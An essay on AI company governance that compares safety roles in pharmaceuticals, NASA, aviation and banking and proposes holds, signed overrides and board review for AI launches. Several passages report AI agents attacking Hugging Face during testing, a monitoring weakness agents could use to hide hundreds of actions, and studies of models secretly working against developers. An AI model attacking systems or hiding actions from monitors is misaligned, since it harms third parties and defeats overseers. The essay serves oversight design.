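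The tendency for other people to become less cautious seems more likely to carry over to AI companies, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to banking. It could be weaker at the top of an AI company, where the chief executive takes part in each major launch and knows that the decision is his. Lower down, it could be stronger because few product managers can judge whether a biology evaluation is sound. They have little choice but to trust the safety lead, and they may not know that the chief executive can overrule her.

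## Offices that combine personal responsibility with the power to stop

An organization can close the gap between a safety lead's accountability and her authority by giving the accountable person power over the launch, as in European medicines law, or by making the person who already has that power accountable for it, as in aviation. NASA and the banks have tried something in between, in which the officer lacks the final power to stop anything but is harder to ignore or remove.

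### The Qualified Person in medicines law

A drug company in the EU can't sell a batch of pills until a particular scientist, the Qualified Person (QP), has certified it. The role dates from 1975, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. According to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*, making one person individually responsible lets the authorities act quickly if a batch has a problem.

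Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), a company needs an authorisation to manufacture medicines, and to get one it must have at least one Qualified Person (QP) "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. A QP normally needs a university degree of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and two years' experience of testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer, or less with a longer degree. A chief executive therefore can't give the job to a loyal deputy who lacks these qualifications. An owner who holds the authorisation and has the qualifications can serve as the QP himself, in which case the same person has both the responsibility and the authority.

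The office will survive the EU's current reform. CaleaEuropeana.ro's *Reformă istorică în sectorul farmaceutic european* (2026) reports that the European Parliament passed a new medicines directive in November 2026. The directive moves the conditions for qualification to an annex, which gives manufacturers no real relief, according to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*. It is expected to apply fully during 2028, according to Mondaq's *Movement On The Pharma Package*.

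The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), its guidance on batch release, explains how certification works:

1. Staff make and test the batch. It stays at the factory, or travels under quarantine to another approved site, with physical or electronic barriers to keep it out of saleable stock.
2. The QP satisfies herself about 21 matters, including the test results, the audits of suppliers and any unfinished investigations. Trained staff can do this work for her, but she remains responsible for it.
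3. She certifies in a register that the batch complies with the law and with its marketing authorisation, the regulator's permission to sell that medicine. Inspectors can see the register for at least five years.
4. The site receives formal notice of her decision and can then move the batch into stock.

*Maintaining control remote working and QP certification* (2020), from Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, calls it essential that no batch goes on sale before the QP's certification formally arrives, even when the QP works from home.

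### When the Qualified Person refuses

If the QP refuses to certify a batch, the company can investigate and bring her better evidence. When something unexpected went wrong in manufacturing or testing, she may still certify the batch if it meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment concludes that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. But *Unexpected Deviations* reports the European Medicines Agency's position that a QP can't certify a batch that fails its specifications, so there is little point in pressing her to do so.

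The company also cannot keep treating a repeated fault as unexpected. Once it discovers the fault, it must apply to change the marketing authorisation for later batches, although in exceptional circumstances certification may continue in the meantime to avoid disrupting supply.

The chief executive can't sign in a QP's place, but he might find another QP who will. Many sites have several, and the directive doesn't prohibit the company from asking a more obliging colleague to look at the same batch. The Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice* (2025), which three British professional bodies maintain, says QPs who disagree should discuss it and take serious differences to senior management. It suggests that a worried QP contact her professional body or the regulator.

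Bringing in a new QP without the regulator noticing is harder. Under the British regulation *Requirements as to qualified persons* (2019), only someone named on the licence or notified to the regulator may act, and the company must give advance notice of a change. The EU directive requires a company to inform the authority immediately if it replaces a QP unexpectedly. Neither text requires the company to get anyone's consent before dismissing a QP, so she has no protection from removal. But a company that dismisses her in the same week she rejects a batch must still report the change to the regulator that inspects its factory.

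The state can set the requirement aside, which is a kind of override, but the company can't exempt itself. In Britain, the requirement doesn't apply to certain special medicines or to products authorised temporarily in an emergency such as an epidemic.

### What a Qualified Person stands to lose

The European Parliament and Council left member states to enforce the duties of a Qualified Person (QP), through administrative measures or a professional code, and allowed them to suspend her as soon as proceedings begin. In Britain, a QP who certifies a batch without ensuring the relevant checks were done has a misconduct case to answer, even if the failure was unintentional. Her professional body can strike her off its register, and the regulator can remove her from the manufacturer's licence. The Royal Society of Chemistry (2022) can also expel a member in a serious case. The code advises every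 QP to carry professional indemnity insurance.

A Qualified Person (QP) has strict duties, but her employer must provide the staff, premises and equipment she needs. If it puts undue pressure on her, she can get confidential advice from an experienced QP through her professional body. The European Commission holds her responsible for whether each batch was properly made and checked, but places ultimate responsibility for a medicine's safety, quality and efficacy on the company that holds the marketing authorisation.

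The best-known recent failure shows how narrow that task is. In July 2018 European regulators began recalling valsartan, a blood-pressure medicine, because an ingredient from the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The European Medicines Agency believed the contamination began when the manufacturing process changed in 2012. QPs had certified affected batches for years. The routine tests didn't look for NDMA, and hardly anyone had expected the process to produce it, so a conscientious QP could have compared every result with the specification and found nothing wrong.

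### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam had damaged the wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not try to get the pictures.

In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the shuttle programme controlled its own schedule and budget and could waive its own technical requirements. The board recommended an independent authority that alone could grant such waivers and would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it "should have no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

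NASA's current arrangement is weaker. Its *Space Flight Program and Project Management Requirements*, an internal rulebook rather than a statute, creates technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health. Programmes do not pay for them. Decisions that leave some risk to safety or to the mission need their formal concurrence, including their agreement that the risk is acceptable. But the programme manager remains ultimately responsible for the programme's safety and success.

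If the manager and the technical authority disagree, the dispute goes up both chains of command, level by level, and can reach the NASA administrator. They should settle it before anyone acts "whenever possible", but the manager may proceed at his own risk during the appeal if the next level up knows. The technical authority therefore has something close to joint approval, although a manager in a hurry could go ahead without it.

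The system had a public test in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declared themselves "no-go" because foam might still break off part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. The two men did not appeal further because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

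The technical authority was useful even though the person in charge overruled it, because everyone knew who had objected, why, and who had decided to go ahead. If the shuttle had been lost, investigators could hardly have blamed O'Connor. NASA's rules set no personal fine for any of these people. They risk their careers, and the administrator also answers to the president and Congress.

Reviewers have worried more about whether the independence lasts. In a 2005 study for NASA, Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT simulated the first version of the technical authority. In about three-quarters of the runs it kept risk down for a long time. In the others it worked well at first and then collapsed, so a few good years are not much evidence that such an arrangement is sound. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some officials working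 on NASA's new rocket and capsule held programme and technical-authority posts at the same time. The office thought this gave them competing interests and recommended that NASA end the practice.

An office with the power to object also depends on someone raising a concern. In July 2013 the astronaut Luca Parmitano nearly drowned when water leaked into his helmet during a spacewalk. The same helmet had leaked a week earlier, but the team had blamed a drink bag. The investigation board found that flight controllers were reluctant to start a formal anomaly report because they thought the process took a lot of resources. The technical authorities had separate funding and a route of appeal, but nobody had brought them a dispute.

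### The accountable manager in aviation

EU aviation law (Regulation 965/2012) requires an airline to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that it can finance all its activities and carry them out in accordance with the rules. The same manager is responsible for setting up an effective management system, which includes managing safety.

American aviation rules define an airline's accountable executive by his powers. He must have final authority over the airline's operations and control the money and staff they require, and he retains "ultimate responsibility" for safety performance. An airline therefore can't lawfully give the title to a specialist with no budget. A similar definition from financial regulators would have helped some compliance officers.

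The safety manager, who is a different person from the accountable executive, coordinates the safety management system, helps to identify hazards, monitors whether the precautions work, and reports regularly to the executive. The post doesn't give her the power to ground the fleet, and the executive can reject her advice. If he does, he is officially responsible for the decision and can't excuse himself by saying that safety was her job.

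Neither set of rules creates a special personal penalty for the accountable manager. Regulators mostly act against the airline, whose certificate they can suspend or revoke, although prosecutors may charge individuals under ordinary criminal law. Inside the company, only the owners or the board can overrule the manager.

Having an accountable manager does not guarantee a well-run airline. European rules already required one in August 2005, when a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus failed to pressurise. Its pilots lost consciousness and it crashed in Greece, killing all 121 people on board. Greek investigators blamed both the crew's mistakes and the airline's poor organisation and safety culture. In 2012 a Greek court convicted the former managing director and other Helios staff of manslaughter, a few months after a court in Cyprus had acquitted airline officials. Someone at the top of the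 company was therefore held responsible, but through criminal law and by only one of the two courts.

A large group can also weaken the arrangement by naming the head of a subsidiary as the responsible person. That person may control all of the subsidiary's spending, but the parent company sets its budget.

### Protecting an officer who has no veto

Banking law protects the head of risk but gives her no general veto. Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 requires banks to have a risk function with "sufficient authority, stature, resources and access" to the board. Its head must be an independent senior manager who can go directly to the directors supervising the executives. The bank may not remove her without those directors' prior approval. A 2024 amendment extends this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit.

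If such a rule had been in force in 2004, the chief executive of HBOS could not have dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, on his own authority. The directors would have had to consider the dismissal first. They might well have backed the chief executive, but they could not have said later that they knew nothing about it.

The protection covers only her job. Management can still override her advice on a loan or a trade, unless the bank has chosen to give her more power, and the directors can override her on anything. Regulators can penalise the bank for a weak risk function, and whether they can also penalise her depends on national law.

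Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, an investment firm it had financed, collapsed, and the Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's London businesses £87 million. British banking rules contained the same removal protection, but a law firm's report for the bank found that staff had identified the growing risks and failed to take urgent action or escalate them properly. Protecting the head of risk from dismissal does little good if her staff don't tell her about the problem.

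The Financial Conduct Authority's rules require a British financial firm to give its money-laundering reporting officer a level of authority and independence, and access to resources and information, "sufficient to enable him to carry out that responsibility". Because the duty falls on the firm, an officer without enough staff can at least say that her employer is breaking a rule.

A firm's money laundering reporting officer can also effectively put a hold on a transaction, which the chief executive can't lift. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, if she suspects that a transaction involves criminal property, she may not consent to it until she has reported it to the National Crime Agency and either received the agency's consent or waited seven working days without a refusal. A refusal stops the transaction for another 31 days, and a court can extend that. Colleagues who know of the suspicion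 and go ahead risk prosecution for money laundering.

The personal risk is correspondingly high. An officer who fails to report despite reasonable grounds for suspicion, or who knowingly gives consent too early, can go to prison for up to five years. A duty to provide resources can also be hard to enforce, as the short-staffed department at Sonali Bank UK showed.

| Office | Strongest power | Who can override it | Who answers for a failure |
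|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified Person | Veto over a batch | Nobody in the company, though another QP might certify; the state can waive the requirement | QP for the certificate; company for the product |
| NASA technical authority | Required concurrence, with appeal | Administrator; a manager can proceed during an appeal | Programme manager, and the administrator if he decides |
| Accountable manager | Control of money and operations | Owners or board | Accountable manager and the airline |
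| Aviation safety manager | Advice to the accountable manager | Accountable manager | Safety manager for her own work |
| Head of risk at an EU bank | Direct access to directors, who must consent to her removal | Management, on most decisions, and the directors | The bank; the officer too in some countries |
| British money-laundering reporting officer | Hold on suspicious transactions | National Crime Agency, by consenting | Officer and firm |

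### What carries over to AI companies

The obvious comparison between a safety lead and a Qualified Person (QP) is misleading in one important respect, because a QP never decides whether a medicine's benefits are worth its side effects. The regulator decides that when it grants the marketing authorisation, and it agrees with the company on a specification that every batch must meet. The QP then checks whether each batch is what the regulator approved.

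Launching a new AI model is closer to approving a new drug. In the invented case at the beginning, the safety lead and the chief executive could have agreed on every test result. They disagreed about whether the filters needed six more weeks of testing, and no registered specification would have settled that question. If the safety lead had a QP's veto, she would be using it on a matter of judgment about which competent people differ, and a disciplinary panel would struggle to tell afterwards whether she had been negligent or unlucky. Penalising a QP for an unintentional lapse is tolerable because the QP can know in advance what to check.

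Part of a launch does resemble batch release. Someone can certify that the company ran the tests its framework promised, that the model going to customers is the version the staff tested, and that the safeguards described in the system card are switched on. These facts can be checked, so strict personal responsibility for them would be fair. But such a certificate would offer only limited reassurance because an AI model, like the recalled valsartan, could pass every agreed test and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test for.

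Refusing a launch also costs the company more than refusing a batch. A QP who rejects one batch usually leaves the company with others to sell, and a factory where she never rejected any would look suspicious. A safety lead who refuses a flagship model may hold up most of a year's expected growth, so the pressure on her and the temptation to replace her will be much stronger. There is also no professional register for safety leads, and the company does not have to tell a regulator that she has left.

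Release is also a natural time to certify a batch, because harm to patients begins afterward. AI models can do damage before release. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when there was no launch for anyone to certify.

NASA's arrangement suits disputed judgments better because it allows for disagreement among informed people and gives them a way to appeal. However, the appeal must go to someone senior to the manager who wants to launch. Griffin ran an agency with many programmes, so he could consider any one of them with some detachment. At an AI company, the chief executive is often the person who wants the launch. In that case the appeal would have to go to the board, and the directors would need to understand the evidence in the few days before the launch.

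The accountable manager is the easiest of these roles to adapt to AI companies. Naming the person who controls the budget and the launch requires no agreement about how dangerous a model is or which tests are good enough, and in most AI companies everyone knows who that person is. But the title matters in aviation largely because the regulator can ground the airline. California, New York and the EU can fine an AI developer, but none requires the kind of operating licence an airline can lose. An accountable executive at an AI company would therefore have less to fear unless the law attached some other consequence to the role.

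## How to match a safety lead's liability to decision rights

A safety lead should be liable only for what she could decide, prevent or truthfully report. Whoever overrides her objection should become liable for the result. Both rules need to be applied with some care.

It's hard to decide what a safety lead could have prevented, because even one who can't stop a launch can still phone a director. She should answer for not using a power, but only if using it had a real chance of changing the outcome. She has a duty to report truthfully regardless of what powers she has.

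If the chief executive were liable for every bad outcome of overriding a hold, he would never override one, and a hold would amount to a veto. If he were liable only for recklessness, he would risk very little by signing an override. A sensible middle course is to make him show that going ahead was reasonable on the evidence he had that day. Putting the burden of proof on him seems fair for fines and bans, since he went ahead after a written warning and knows best why he did, but people shouldn't have to prove their innocence to stay out of prison.

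A company can adopt only part of this by itself. It can assign decision rights, cut pay and dismiss people, but fining or banning an individual requires a law, and the AI statutes in California, New York and the EU don't provide for either penalty. The company's internal rules would still be useful in court as evidence of who had the power to do what.

### Who would decide and who would answer

The table applies the principle to six matters. "Committee" means a board committee of directors who don't work for the chief executive.

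| Matter | Who proposes | Who can hold | Who can override | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation quality | Safety lead, who writes the test plan | Safety lead, until the planned tests are finished | Chief executive, on time and money but not on results | Safety lead for competent work; chief executive for gaps that his cuts caused |
| Safety report | Safety lead | Safety lead, by refusing to sign | Nobody; the chief executive can publish his disagreement under his own name | Each signatory for their own statements |
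| Internal deployment | Head of research | Safety lead | Chief executive | Head of research; chief executive after an override |
| Public launch | Head of product | Safety lead | Chief executive, unless the committee stops him | Chief executive |
| Continued training | Head of research | Safety lead or the engineer on duty | Chief executive, once the committee agrees | Head of research; chief executive after an override |
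| Incident response | Head of security | Safety lead, by keeping the model offline | Chief executive | Head of security for containment; chief executive for telling victims and authorities; safety lead for passing on what she knows |

A hold on internal deployment causes relatively little disruption because no customers are waiting, so the safety lead should be able to impose one on weaker evidence than she would need to delay a launch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where such a hold made sense. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

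An agent can do damage during training before the safety lead has read the logs, so a hold on training has to be faster, and the engineer on duty can also stop a run. The chief executive can wait a day or two for the committee, because a paused run can usually resume from a saved copy of the model.

The people named in the table also have to be the ones who make the decisions. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries reporting by *The New York Times*, cites employees who said the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions. They said Altman was not closely involved. A rule that named only Altman would miss the executives who grant or refuse most requests, though it would give him a reason to pay closer attention.

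### The parts of the design and how they fail

A hold on a launch should last long enough to repeat a test, perhaps 14 days, with one renewal if the committee agrees. When that time runs out, the launch should stay blocked until the chief executive signs an override or the safety lead withdraws her objection. If the hold simply lapsed, people could defeat it by waiting, and the launch would go ahead without anyone having decided that it should.

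A fixed period may also be wrong for the problem. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety bar, not a set delay. The safety lead should therefore state at the start what evidence would end the hold, and someone outside the product team should check that evidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows that this checking can lag. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but three weeks after it resumed training its most capable models, the two groups had not verified the fixes.

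When the chief executive overrides the safety lead, the record should contain her objection in her own words, his reasons for going ahead, and the facts that would change his mind. He should send it to the committee within 24 hours and at least two days before launch, because directors who hear about the override after launch can only complain. Over time, though, lawyers may reduce the reasons to standard phrases.

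A more serious failure is an override that nobody signs. According to DT Next, two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could ship on time, and the employees said that no new protections followed. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously. Under the matching principle, that reply would have been an override, and the executives who sent it would have had to sign it. If an objection gets no answer within two working days, that should count as an override by whoever received the objection.

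Direct access to the board does little good if using it looks hostile. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* account, describes how Altman responded when OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, raised problems with him. He brought human resources staff to their one-to-one meetings for several weeks, until she decided not to share her concerns with the board. Murati was one of the most senior people in the company, so the right to contact directors might do little on its own for a safety lead. A private monthly meeting with the directors would be better, since nobody could read anything into the lead's attendance, though it would still fail if the lead used the meetings to reassure them.

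She also needs time to test. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson complained that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. A minimum testing period should begin when her team receives the final model and restart if the company materially changes it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers some usable triggers for new tests, such as giving the model new tools or using it to run significant internal operations. The budget should reserve computing power every quarter, because a company can postpone a multi-year promise. The likely failure is that managers treat the minimum testing period as the normal one.

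Protection against removal has to cover more than dismissal, since a company can also quietly transfer a safety lead, as OpenAI did with Mądry, or break up her team. A company should therefore need the committee's consent to transfer the safety lead, shrink her job or abolish it. A fixed term of about three years would also help. OpenAI's one-year terms for the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group bring in fresh views, but they also let a company get rid of a chair it finds difficult by waiting for the term to end.

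This protects the safety lead but not the researchers she relies on. Financial Express reported that three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 addressed an open letter to board members and the Safety and Security Committee, but they had already lost their jobs by then. The committee could review the dismissal of any safety researcher fired within six months of making a written objection. Directors might well have upheld these three dismissals, but someone other than management would have seen the evidence. The committee must also be free to remove a safety lead who is bad at the job, or the protection will keep her in the post.

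An indemnity is a company's promise to pay someone's legal costs and sometimes what a court orders them to pay. The safety lead's indemnity should cover her costs as they arise and continue after she leaves. It should also let her choose her own lawyer, because the company's best defence may be to blame her. It shouldn't cover deliberate lies. The company also shouldn't reimburse a chief executive who is fined for unreasonably overriding her, since that would defeat the purpose of the fine. Insurance is a useful backup if the company goes bankrupt, but Anthropic warns in its share filing that a catastrophic incident may be uninsurable.

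Finally, the safety lead's liability should cover only competence and candour. Competence means running the agreed tests properly and using the hold when the company's rules call for it. Candour means giving the results, and her doubts about them, to the people who decide. To limit hindsight bias, an outside expert could approve the test plan in advance, so that investigators judge her work by the plan rather than by the accident. She might then stop looking for problems the plan left out, so the rules should never penalise her for running an extra test that turns up bad news.

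### Three ways to assign the final decision

A safety lead with a veto shares responsibility for everything she lets through, and the chief executive may come to treat her approval as protection from blame. A veto works better for factual questions than for disputed judgments, much as it does for a Qualified Person in a drug factory.

A safety lead who can place a hold, subject to the chief executive's override, can force a delay and a written decision. When the chief executive signs the override, responsibility for the danger she named moves from her to him. This works only if the directors read what he sends them and are willing to act.

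The simplest model is to make the chief executive solely accountable for a launch, roughly as aviation law does with an airline's accountable executive. The safety lead advises and gains no new power. This works only if the chief executive has something to lose, and a founder with a majority of the votes may not. It can also be hard to prove what the chief executive knew, unless he or she has to sign a statement listing every open objection before each launch.

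### One launch under each model

Suppose a company prohibits launching any model that, with its safeguards on, can break into more than 2 of 20 simulated office networks. The events below take place under a hold with an override.

- Day 1. The research team hands over the final version of a new model. The launch is due on day 15.
- Day 8. The model breaks into 5 of the 20 networks. Its filters catch plain requests for an attack, but miss an attack that the user spreads over several innocent-looking conversations.
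- Day 9. A repeat test gives a result of 6. The safety lead places a 14-day hold and writes that she will lift it when the result falls to 2. Engineers expect better filters to take five weeks.
- Day 12. The chief executive signs an override. He argues that a rival has already released a model with similar skills, and that new monitoring will shut down suspicious accounts within an hour. Nobody has tried out the monitoring yet.
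- Day 13. The committee hears the safety lead alone and then the chief executive. Two of its three directors vote to let the launch proceed.
- Day 15. The company launches the model.
- Day 60. Criminals use the spread-out method to break into a hospital group's network. The monitoring takes nine hours to shut down their accounts, and the hospitals cancel a week of operations.

| | Veto | Hold with override | Chief executive alone accountable |
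|---|---|---|---|
| On day 15 | No launch; new filters expected around day 44 | Launch | Launch |
| Who answers for the launch | Chief executive and safety lead, if she later approves it | Chief executive; directors for how well they examined his reasons | Chief executive |
| What the safety lead answers for | Her tests, her report and any approval | Her tests and her report | Her tests and her advice |
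| Best evidence of who decided | Her written refusal or approval | The hold, the override and the committee's minutes | Whatever she put in writing, and his launch statement if the rules require one |

Under the hold, investigators would focus on the override. The chief executive's point about the rival has some merit, because the criminals might have used the rival's model instead. His claim about the monitoring is much weaker, because he relied on a one-hour response that nobody had tested. The head of security would also have to explain why the response took nine hours.

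A veto would probably have prevented this attack if the safety lead had stood firm. But if she had accepted the promise of better monitoring on day 12 and approved the launch, she would have had to answer alongside the chief executive for a decision she had called unsafe three days earlier. A veto raises her liability as well as her power, and she would still be liable if colleagues pressured her into not using it.

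The result changes if her team never tried the spread-out method. If the method was well known and she left it out of the plan, she should answer for that under all three models. But blaming her would be unfair, whatever powers she had, if hardly anyone in the field had thought of it.

For most launches, the hold with an override looks like the best of the three. It gives the chief executive a reason to listen to the safety lead without making one employee decide how much risk the public should bear. It would work better if the safety lead also had a narrow veto, limited to facts she can check, such as whether the version going to customers is the one her team tested.

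### Objections and replies

Critics of a safety veto say it gives one employee too much power. They are right that she could be mistaken, and that nobody elected her to decide what the public may use. The same is true of the chief executive, but he at least answers to a board for both delay and harm. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants many people at different levels to have a veto over training, use and release, ideally including the board and technical staff. That would make each person less important but would stop more good work. If three people each independently blocked 60% of dangerous launches and 10% of safe ones, together they would block about 94% of the dangerous ones and 27% of the safe ones. A hold that someone can override keeps most of the warnings with fewer permanent refusals.

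Another objection is that a chief executive will probably appoint someone compliant if he can. Requiring the committee's consent only partly solves this, because directors tend to choose from the candidates he shows them. Personal liability for a lack of candour helps a little more. A compliant safety lead could still decline to object, but she would risk a penalty of her own if she described a failed test as a pass, and an embedded outside evaluator might notice.

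The hold may also go unused. A year without holds could mean that product teams fix problems early because they fear a hold, or that the safety lead is afraid to impose one. Outsiders would struggle to tell which. Making some holds automatic would help, because a failed threshold test would then block the launch without her having to confront the product team. OpenAI has proposed something similar for training runs, which would pause automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time.

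Overrides could become routine in the same way. If ten overrides pass without an accident, the eleventh will be easy to sign, especially if the safety lead objects to everything. The company could publish the number of holds and overrides each year, and the committee could order an outside review after the third override in a year. Frequent overrides may be justified if the threshold is too low, but then the company should change the threshold openly instead of ignoring it each time.

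Independence can also cut safety staff off from the people who build models. The power to impose a hold could make this worse, because researchers may be less open with a colleague who can stop their work. The safety lead therefore needs a right to see the records, as well as good relations with researchers. OpenAI's September guidelines partly meet this need by requiring tamper-proof records of what agents do in training and giving auditors enough access to check the safety documents.

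The last objection, that the board knows too little, is the hardest to answer. Directors have two days to judge a dispute between people who have spent weeks on it. They need their own technical adviser, and they need to decide only whether the chief executive's reasons are good enough to go ahead despite the safety lead's objection. Much also depends on the default, because a confused committee will let a launch through if it proceeds unless they stop it. Making the launch wait for their approval means the chief executive has to convince them. That seems the better default after a failed threshold test, when the company's own rule is against launching.

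OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has stronger legal backing than most. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware made oversight by its chair, Zico Kolter, a key part of the 2025 agreements that let the company restructure. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt releases. Legal authority makes the directors harder for management to ignore, though it doesn't give them technical knowledge.

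### Whether current proposals move a decision right

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would improve information about AI risk, but for a safety lead it matters more whether those proposals let anyone other than the chief executive stop something.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing on GovAI's blog, suggested that Anthropic could require the board's approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. This would give the board a decision right that it now has only when the company's case relies on marginal risk. A Responsible Scaling Officer with doubts could then try to convince the board as well as the chief executive. The rule would be weaker if management decided which models were above that level. Williams and Freund also suggested minimum staffing or investment for Anthropic's safety goals, which would protect resources without changing who decides on launches.

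METR's example framework adopts the four risk roles in the EU's Code of Practice. Its summary of the decision process allows work to proceed only when someone deems the risk acceptable, but doesn't specify who. A company could therefore copy the framework without changing who holds each decision right. METR acknowledges the document's limits and does not present it as its own recommendation.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", with exceptions such as its model designs, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six there for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their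 developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Altman pledged.

These evaluators can't pause a training run or delay a launch. They could still help a safety lead a good deal, because an independent witness to a failed test makes it harder for a chief executive to claim she never warned him. They would help more if they briefed the board committee before a launch instead of only publishing their findings afterwards.

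OpenAI's plan for safety cases goes furthest. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Bu (卜) gives the details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone who did not write the case writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply to it. The case then goes to a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.

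The guidelines give a safety officer a real decision right and put responsibility on the person who wants the run, much as the matching principle would. However, the veto covers training, and the chief executive still makes the final decision on launches. Jain has reported to Glaese since the July merger, so if both are among the reviewers, Jain can veto her boss's project but must expect that boss to review her performance. The guidelines would be much stronger if they protected the safety officer from removal and set a rule for what happens when Altman disagrees with a veto. OpenAI said it was still putting the guidelines into practice.

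A later OpenAI proposal is broader but transfers less authority. Altman and Brockman suggested that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate whenever their models are about to cross an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play. The proposal gives nobody the power to reject a company's proof. Common standards could still make overrides rarer, because a chief executive would find it harder to argue that a rival was already taking the same risk.

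The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It asks each company for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee receives reports from the team and the auditor and is responsible for making sure the company fixes any problems. The accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the accord is one page long and that the president described the approach as "self-policing".

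By early December the companies had mostly agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they were to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" for the board committee to meet by the end of January to review compliance.

The accord does not require a company to wait for the committee before it trains or launches a model, so it improves oversight without changing who makes those decisions. But it would give each of the six companies a committee to which the chief executive could send a signed override. A company could go further by requiring that committee to meet before any launch to which the safety lead objects.
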